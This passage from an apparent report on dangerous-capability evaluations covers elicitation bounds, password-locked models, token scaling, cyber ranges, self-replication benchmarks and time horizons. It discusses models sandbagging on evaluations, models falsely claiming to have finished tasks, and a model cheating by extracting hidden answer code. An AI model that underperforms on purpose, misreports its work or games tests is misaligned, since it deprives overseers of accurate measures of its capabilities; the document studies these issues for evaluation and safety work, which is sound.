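All of this raises a score, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe wants to know how much higher the score could go. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two answers that depend on different assumptions.

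*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that people could get out of a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it. A team of testers stands in for those people. If the testers outnumber the likely attackers, are more skilled, and have access to the same published methods, then the attackers probably can't get the model to do anything the testers couldn't. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists.

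This holds only while conditions stay the same. As scaffolds and training methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test and must still control the model to act on the result. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to match what anyone who might ever work on the model could get it to do, including with methods that don't exist yet.

*Generalisation-bounding elicitation* deals with the model itself. Something the model encounters in use may bring out an ability it never showed in the test. For instance, a model that sandbagged in the test might start to try once it sees signs that the test is over. Hiring more testers doesn't settle this, because the question is how the model would behave on inputs the testers haven't given it.

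A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has trained to comply with every request. This should remove any reluctance that shows up across many tasks, since the training would have encountered it. But a model that held back on only a few strategically important tasks might keep doing so. The developer can then train the model directly on the dangerous skill and test it on similar tasks. For this to give a bound, Redwood Research argues, three things have to be true:

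1. If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises it for holding back.
3. The training then removes the behaviour.

The first can fail when there are too few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training, and the model holds back on only one of the ten. Half the time that task ends up in the test set, and the training may never have touched the behaviour. The second can fail because people aren't always good teachers for an agent. On one set of research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. The third can fail if the model avoids its best strategies during trial-and-error training, because training can't reward strategies the model doesn't try. Human supervisors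 can counter this by naming a strategy and checking that the model follows it.

Holding back is not easy for the model either. If it underperforms on a few tasks, those results will look odd beside the rest. If it underperforms on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve it will tend to train the behaviour away. But evaluators can notice an odd result only if they know roughly what to expect, and for a new combination of tools there may be no earlier scores to compare with.

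### Testing elicitation on a model with a password

Researchers can check whether an elicitation method works by hiding a known ability and trying to recover it. Redwood Research describes one such test, from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by Greenblatt and colleagues. The testers train a model to behave like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They then apply their elicitation method without the password and compare the result with the model's score when it gets the password. For example, if the model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and elicitation raises the score without the password to 55%, the method has recovered 35 of the 40 hidden percentage points.

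In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggested, but did not firmly require, putting a password-locked model through the entire evaluation, including the rules for repairs. A sound procedure should give the same final score with or without the lock. The score without the lock provides a known ceiling, which an ordinary test lacks.

A good recovery rate may not carry over to a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons, because developers build the password lock deliberately and one that arose during training might work differently. Redwood Research thinks testing a varied set of artificial locks would do much to address this concern, since the argument for why training removes underperformance depends little on the mechanism. Even with varied locks, the test only measures recovery of abilities that the testers already knew how to elicit, so a method that passes might still miss an ability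 that nobody has ever drawn out.

### The lower-bound objection and safety margins

Like Sharkey and colleagues, Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests give only a lower bound on capability. They argue this because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the maximum, and their main example is Naptime's jump from 5% to 71%. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material it reads while working.

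Testers can add a safety margin to their results to allow for improvements they didn't find. METR recommends a margin that covers both the developer's own progress before the next evaluation and the work of outsiders who might steal the model. In its 2024 experiment, METR tried to find out how large the margin should be.

If a score of 70% on the same tasks would be dangerous, the margin added to the agent's 49% determines whether it appears safe. A margin of 8 points, the gain from METR's scaffold work, gives 57%, which is well below the threshold. A margin of about 25 points, the gain from OpenAI's training, gives about 74%, which is above it. The appropriate margin therefore depends on how much competent work has already gone into the model, and a margin based on a well-trained model is too small for one that has had little of that work. No sensible margin would have covered the 66 points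 that Naptime added.

A second team can test the first team's margin. The METR guidelines suggest asking another group to try to improve the result substantially, and later comparing the projected performance with what agents achieve. An 8-point margin looks more reasonable if the second team spends a month and gains 3 points, but a gain of 15 would mean the first team's attestation was wrong. Two teams that rely on the same published techniques will tend to miss the same things, so the second should ideally have different expertise, such as experience of real attacks.

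Barnett and Thiergart accepted a version of this reply for misuse. Testers don't need the model's maximum performance if they can reliably get more out of it than attackers can. Testers may have advantages, including versions without safety training and the ability to train the model for the dangerous task, as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short of this standard, and doubted that testers could match a hostile state, but they considered the standard achievable in principle.

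They don't extend this to an AI system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Such a system might use abilities that neither team had found, and people can't train a model to reveal a skill for which they have no examples. METR's experiment measured how much *people* had gained from a model by working on it, so it is little help in estimating the margin needed for such a system.

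## How results grow with tokens and attempts

Testers can also underestimate an agent by stopping it too early. They can check for this by giving the agent more tokens or more attempts and seeing whether it solves more tasks.

### Why combining tools takes so many tokens

A reachability calculation finds what a set of tools can do together without trying every chain, but an agent has to make the calls. Each result goes into the text that the model reads before its next step, even when the chain leads nowhere, as it often does.

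If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that text, the model reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens over 100 steps, or about 5 million. Over 50 steps, it reads about 1.3 million. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the tokens it reads, unless the scaffold shortens the history along the way.

Finding a way around a missing tool can also take many tokens. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the models usually found a substitute, such as starting Python from the command line, and their success rates fell only slightly. But on the 79 Intercode puzzles, token use rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The models spent some of those tokens calling the missing tool, which their instructions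 still mentioned. Under a tight token cap, many of these runs would have ended before the workaround succeeded, and removing the tool would have seemed to reduce success much more.

### A curve instead of a score

METR (2026) treats an agent's score as a function of the tokens, time or money that testers spend on it. A test at one budget gives a single point on that curve. Suppose agent X solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 32% with 50 million, while agent Y solves 20% and 60% at the same budgets. A test at 1 million tokens would rank X above Y, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about a well-funded attacker.

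Testers can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. They record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. For any smaller budget, they count the runs that had not yet reached one as failures. METR points out that this matches a real low-budget test only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller budget. An agent told it has 1 million tokens may explore less and answer sooner, so the curve can be too low at small budgets.

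### Gains on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AISI drew such curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The five main benchmarks covered command-line tasks, changes to existing software, advanced mathematics, medical conversations and expert questions from many fields. The paper also reuses AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks.

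All six models used the same simple scaffold. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (compaction). A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. In half the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. In both cases, a run counted as a success if any answer was correct.

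The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the study's cap. The gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses points on its own scale. The last column covers the runs without feedback.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Cap in the study | Gain | Runs that used up the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
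| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0% |

The two large gains varied a great deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks.

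The software gains in the table are much smaller than the one in AISI's July 2026 summary. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures are compatible because the table starts from the most generous limits in common use, where the models had already made most of their gains.

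AISI does not specify whether the 25% gain is relative or in percentage points. The six models finished at about 66% on these two benchmarks, so they started near 53% if the gain is relative and near 41% if it is 25 points. The same summary gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens. This can't be an average of 22 points for the same models, because their average gain in the full study was only 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. A relative gain of 22% that ends at their average score of 42% would be about 7.5 points, which fits within that total. The 25% is therefore probably relative too, or about 13 points, unless AISI was describing its best model instead of the average.

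In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of all AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the last. On simulated networks that require much longer attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

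### Human time and tokens

Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. It estimated that tokens grow with human time as a power law, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

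As a rule of thumb, AISI also says that a task that takes a human a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. If each step means a thousandfold increase, the rule is far too steep, because under the power law, going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by only 18 to 60. The points also scatter widely around the trend, so the trend gives only a rough idea of how many tokens a new task will need.

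A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take humans about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million. The cap also affects estimates of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, if the length doubled every 80 days at the smaller budget, it would double every 50 days at the larger one.

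Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the task is larger from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. An agent that uses 10 million tokens on a ten-hour task may be just as economical as one that uses 1 million on a one-hour task, so a rising token bill doesn't mean that agents are becoming wasteful.

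### Why extra tokens sometimes don't help

In HealthBench, an agent replies to a medical conversation and a grader scores the reply against criteria written by doctors. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes a program can run it and fix any errors, but the agents in HealthBench had no tools and no way to find out what a reply was missing.

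The runs with and without feedback give some support to this. On Terminal-Bench, telling a model whether its answer was right made no significant difference to its eventual success, as one would expect if it could already check by running commands. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, submitting further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Part of that difference may come from guessing, since a model told that its answer is wrong can keep trying others.

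On HealthBench itself, telling the models their scores made no significant difference, perhaps because a total doesn't show which criteria the reply missed. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the grading may have been too coarse to register improvements.

To benefit from more tokens, a model that can check its work must also act on what it learns. In the joint exercise, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, yet doubling the cap to 5 million added almost nothing to its success rate of about 10%. The lack of a way to check can't explain why newer models kept improving up to 50 million tokens on the AISI puzzles while Model E did not improve here, because the two sets are the same kind of task.

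Seah and colleagues found a better explanation in the transcripts. In 55% of Model E's runs, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. In one run it repeatedly wrote that it was giving up but never did. Model F usually did give up, and it hit the cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs.

A single doubling is a weak test, however, because chance could easily hide a three-point rise in success between two sets of 400 runs. Model E's curve was already almost flat before 1 million tokens, which is stronger evidence. The result is convincing for this model, but it is weak evidence about models that recover from mistakes better.

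Extra tokens also add little when the budget is already ample. Raising the budget above 16 million tokens improved SWE-Bench Pro scores by only 0.3 points. METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens, with little effect.

### Several attempts at one task

Testers can spend the same tokens on several fresh attempts instead of one long run. To estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, they make *n* attempts, count the *c* successes and use the formula that also applied to planted solutions:

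1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, and an attacker could make five attempts. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs. Eight runs failed, so C(8, 5) = 56 of those choices contain only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

The formula gives the right answer on average. A simpler calculation takes the success rate as 20% and computes 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 67%. That would be correct if the true rate were known to be 20%, but when the rate is estimated from ten runs, the simpler calculation gives answers that are too low on average. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the two methods nearly agree, at 68% for the formula and 67% for the simpler calculation. The formula is still imprecise when there are few runs. With 2 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be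 anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from 12% to 98%.

Testers should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. An agent with an average success rate of 20% might have a 20% chance on every task, so that five attempts would solve about 67% of them. Or it might always solve one task in five and never solve the rest, so that extra attempts would add nothing. In the joint exercise, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of Intercode's 79 puzzles, and Model E did so on 39, so repeated attempts would have helped both considerably.

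The formula also assumes the attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't affect or predict the outcome of another on the same task. This assumption fails if the agent keeps notes between runs, or if its first attempt locks an account that the second needs. A network fault during the test can make all ten runs fail together. Repeated submissions within a run aren't independent either, because the model has read its earlier answers.

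Splitting a fixed token budget across several attempts can leave every attempt too short to finish. If a tool chain takes 3 million tokens to complete, a budget of 10 million covers three full attempts, but ten attempts of 1 million would all fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full cap with ten runs that shared it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average rose from 41.7% with one run to 60.6% with ten, while on SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%. On Terminal-Bench, splitting began to help only when the total budget reached between 5 million and 10 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 still did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

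### When an attacker can't use the best attempt

Counting the best of many attempts makes sense if somebody can tell which one worked. An attacker who wants a password knows when the agent has found it. But ten plausible sets of instructions for a dangerous experiment may be useless to somebody who can't tell which is correct. On HealthBench, ten short runs raised the share of conversations with at least one reply above the study's pass mark from 50% to 78%. However, a patient who received all ten replies wouldn't have the doctors' criteria for choosing between them.

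The same problem arises within one run. McFadyen and colleagues took the runs in which models got no feedback and scored the first or last answer instead of the best. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good reply with a worse one. In a small pilot, having a language model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so testers shouldn't assume that an attacker without expertise has to guess which answer is best.

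Failure can also have a price. Suppose each attempt to break into a network has a 20% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of success within five attempts is

0.2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 33%,

where 0.4 is the chance that an attempt fails without anybody noticing. That is half the 67% for five attempts without consequences, and even unlimited attempts would bring it only to a third. If the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the target, though, most of the failures cost nothing and the higher figure is closer to the truth.

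### Reporting the budget

Evaluators often leave out the information readers need to judge how results grow with tokens and attempts. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the study's benchmarks, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. The token budget was missing from 69% of them, the number of attempts per task from 56% and any limit on cost from 93%.

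A useful report gives the score at several budgets, the cap, the cost and the share of runs that the cap stopped. It also states how many attempts and submissions the agent had, whether the agent received feedback, and whether one correct answer among many counted as success. The share of runs stopped by the cap can't replace scores at several budgets, because it doesn't show whether more tokens would help. It was high for Model E on Cybench, where extra tokens didn't help, and also on Terminal-Bench, where all six models were still improving at the cap.

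McFadyen and colleagues decide whether a curve is still rising by looking at the last doubling of the token budget. If an agent solves 37% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million, it is gaining 3 / log₁₀ 2, or about 10 percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. This rule is fragile on small benchmarks. With FrontierMath's twelve tasks and five runs of each, a single success in the second half of the budget is enough for a curve to count as still rising.

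The cost of a success should include the cost of failed attempts. AISI and Irregular use cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time costs $50 per success.

AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest, so that testers don't pay for hopeless runs. This is sensible, but it can hide capability. Suppose 100 runs with a small cap cost $400 and produce 20 successes, at $20 each, while the same runs with a larger cap cost $1,000 and produce 28, at about $36 each. An attacker who badly wants one of the eight extra results would still pay for the larger cap.

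A low cap can still be reasonable if the report explains it. UK AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on its narrower hacking tasks, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do.

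## Estimating success on long chains from shorter steps

Some tasks are impractical to run from start to finish at any token budget. An agent might need weeks to set up a business, and testers can't let one copy itself across the internet as a test. Rare successes are also hard to observe, since an agent that completes a task once in 400 attempts needs 400 runs on average to succeed. Testers often run parts of the task instead and calculate the chance of completing the whole.

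### Multiplying the steps

The simplest calculation multiplies the success rates of the steps. Suppose the invoice agent's monthly job has grown to ten steps. All ten must succeed, and each has a 90% chance whatever happened before it. The agent then finishes the job with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Suppose the agent can retry each failed step once, and each retry has an independent 90% chance of success. A step then fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of finishing all ten steps becomes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

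Small improvements in each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the whole chain, especially a long one. With 32 steps, raising each step's success rate from 95% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this effect can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly.

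### Why the product can be wrong

The 90% figure holds only if every failure is random. If the agent fails a step because it can't read Danish, it will probably fail the retry as well, and the job's chance of success stays near 35%.

Shared causes can also make the product too low. If all ten steps depend on the shared folder, which loads correctly 90% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong, each step scores 90% when tested separately. But the steps succeed or fail together, so the agent finishes the job 90% of the time, not the 35% that the product gives.

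Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the job. An agent may notice near the end that its total doesn't match the bank statement, then go back and correct an amount it misread earlier. It may also be able to skip some steps. If a supplier's website offers a monthly statement, the agent can download that instead of opening the invoices. If this shortcut works in a fifth of the cases where the ten-step route fails, the chance of finishing rises from 35% to 35% + 0.2 × 65% = 48%.

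Handing work from one step to the next, by contrast, usually makes the real success rate lower than the estimate. Testers tend to start each step from a tidy prepared state, such as a spreadsheet with clear column names. In a full run, the agent has to work with the spreadsheet it made itself, and it may have only a summary of its original instructions. If each of the nine handovers has a 3% chance of spoiling the work, the 35% estimate falls to about 27%.

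### Milestones and expert help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the product rule into a formal method for dangerous-capability evaluations. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, testers divide a task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They use a human-written solution to start the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply the success rates.

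Estimating the pass rate at each milestone and multiplying the rates gives a more precise estimate than the same amount of testing on full runs. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task about once in 400 attempts. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them would fail at the first milestone. A hundred tries at each milestone would take about as much testing, because each try covers only part of the task. The variance of the resulting estimate would be about a tenth as large.

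For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. The model proposes several possible next actions, and the testers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the *i*th action multiplies the estimated chance of success by

1 / (*i*(*i* + 1)).

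If the expert picks the first action twice and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48. The factors for all possible positions add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities.

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times to measure the actual success rate. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent gave the right result at every milestone in order, the milestone estimate agreed with the actual rate on all but one task. When they counted only the final answer, the milestone estimates were too low, and on seven of the ten tasks the actual rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval.

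The multiplication itself therefore worked. The estimates were too low because agents also reached the right answer in ways that the milestones left out, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with a strict order. Tasks such as fixing a large program have no natural order, so the error would probably be larger for them. More capable agents may also find more ways that the milestones leave out.

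Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates were far too low and showed little relation to actual success rates. Its main fault is that every step at least halves the estimate, however easy the step is. For ten steps that the agent would almost never get wrong by itself, the estimate is still at most 1 in 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing better methods from the study of rare events. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) later tried an approach that doesn't divide tasks into steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares six ways to predict agents' benchmark scores from information such as training compute, release dates and results on other tests. Testers can use such forecasts to anticipate a rise in scores, but they still need a benchmark that resembles the dangerous task.

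### What forty failures prove

Dangerous-capability tests often end with no success at any milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

They reanalysed one of the DeepMind tasks, with four milestones. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten tries at every milestone. A model can fail forty times in a row even if its success rate is above zero. With an 8.8% chance at each milestone, it would do so 2.5% of the time, since 0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025.

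If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. We can then conclude from the forty failures, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, we can conclude this for only 10 attempts. With an 8.8% success rate, such an agent would average about 15 successes in 169 attempts and need only four, so it would almost certainly finish.

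A tool can change how much progress an agent keeps after a failure. An agent that can save files between attempts may not have to repeat earlier work. Giving it storage could therefore invalidate a safety estimate even if its success rate doesn't improve at any milestone.

The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on whether failures erase progress. Suppose testers want to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. They need to see about 1,200 failures in a row if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase nothing.

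Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal, and that its chance of reaching each milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check either assumption. The results from Højmark and colleagues give good reason to doubt the first, and an agent that learns from its failures would violate the second.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

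Testers can avoid these assumptions by running the whole chain in a simulation. AISI built two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long attack. One imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack, and the other imitates an industrial control system and requires a 7-step attack. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

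With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

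Counting steps makes the best run look closer to success than it was. It completed 69% of the steps, but AISI estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The last ten steps would therefore take more than half of the expert's time.

Later models finished both attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the attack on the industrial system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the company network could easily be due to chance.

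The results also show that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If all the steps in a range were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate over the company network's 32 steps would mean that Mythos Preview passed each step 98.4% of the time. A 30% success rate over the industrial system's 7 steps would mean it passed each step only 84% of the time. Applying the 98.4% rate to the industrial system would have given a predicted success rate of 89%, compared with the actual 30%.

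The agents started with access to an undefended network. On a defended network, failed steps would reduce an agent's chances of success, so these success rates don't carry over to real organisations. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

### Testing the parts of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself across the internet without help might be very hard to stop. In 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* divided this capability into four parts:

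- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- getting copies to run on new computers;
- acquiring money or computing power;
- keeping access to those computers for a long time.

The full *RepliBench* suite has 86 tasks in 20 families. Agents attempt them in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families.

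An agent can meet that standard with a low success rate. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It would almost never complete a chain of several steps on the first try if each step had that same success rate.

AISI deliberately concludes from these tests only that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do all the parts. A model that can do every part might still fail at the whole task. For example, it might copy the weights in one test and set up a server in another, but lose track of the plan when it has to do both over several weeks.

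Failing one step rules out success on the whole chain only if the chain requires that step. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. This would be a serious obstacle for an agent working alone, but much less of one if a person opened the account for it. AISI allows for this possibility and also expected better image generation to help later models pass.

Some low scores may have shared a cause other than inability. AISI saw some models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, and others refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated. Such behavior can lower scores on many components at once, so better elicitation might raise them all together.

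AISI has since moved to tracking a simplified set of self-replication tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Scores on them have risen fast, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The rise shows that models have become better at the individual steps, but it doesn't measure how often a model could complete the whole chain.

### Time horizons

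METR tests agents on whole tasks of many lengths instead of dividing tasks into steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

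If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points make *b* about 0.8.

A task of about nine hours is as long as four tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, each with a 50% chance of success. The product rule therefore gives a 6% chance of completing it, but the curve gives 24%. One reason for the gap may be that agents recover from mistakes during long tasks. Another is that GPT-5's failures weren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an agent that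 is good at a certain kind of work may well get through several hours of it.

The product rule applies again when a long job is a collection of separate tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of solving each of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would get all thousand right about once in 23,000 attempts. METR doesn't count such a collection as a thousand-hour task.

### What the 50% threshold hides

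An agent with a two-hour time horizon fails half of two-hour tasks. For work that has to go right the first time, GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success is more relevant, though the agent still fails one in five tasks of that length. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

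A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 20% chance of completing tasks that take people about 12.5 hours. If it has that chance on each such task, rather than always solving some and never solving others, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

These calculations also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks became barely harder for AIs as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes, though difficulty rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small change in an agent's success rate could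 move an 80% horizon like GPT-5's by many minutes.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than any particular horizon.

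Cheating can make a horizon hard to interpret. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

### Long tasks and judgement

Many of the tests also have too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more, and METR considers the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. AISI has the same problem with its separate hacking tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens.

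METR responded in its November 2026 update by adding harder tasks, which it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on tasks where success can be checked automatically. For these tasks, results on whole long tasks are more direct evidence than an estimate made by multiplying success rates on short steps, so a low estimate shouldn't outweigh them.

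The same update included tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

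Results from everyday work suggest a much larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI published about its own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate for the leading models was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability rather than a direct METR measurement, and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 133, and METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

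For long chains, the difference between checkable work and judgement probably matters more than length alone. An agent can fix a program that crashes, but if it chooses a poor research direction, it may not find out until it has built weeks of work on it. Suppose a chain has nine checkable steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one judgement that the agent gets right 30% of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 27% chance of completing the chain, and making the nine checkable steps perfect would raise it only to 30%.

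## What tools dangerous-capability evaluations grant

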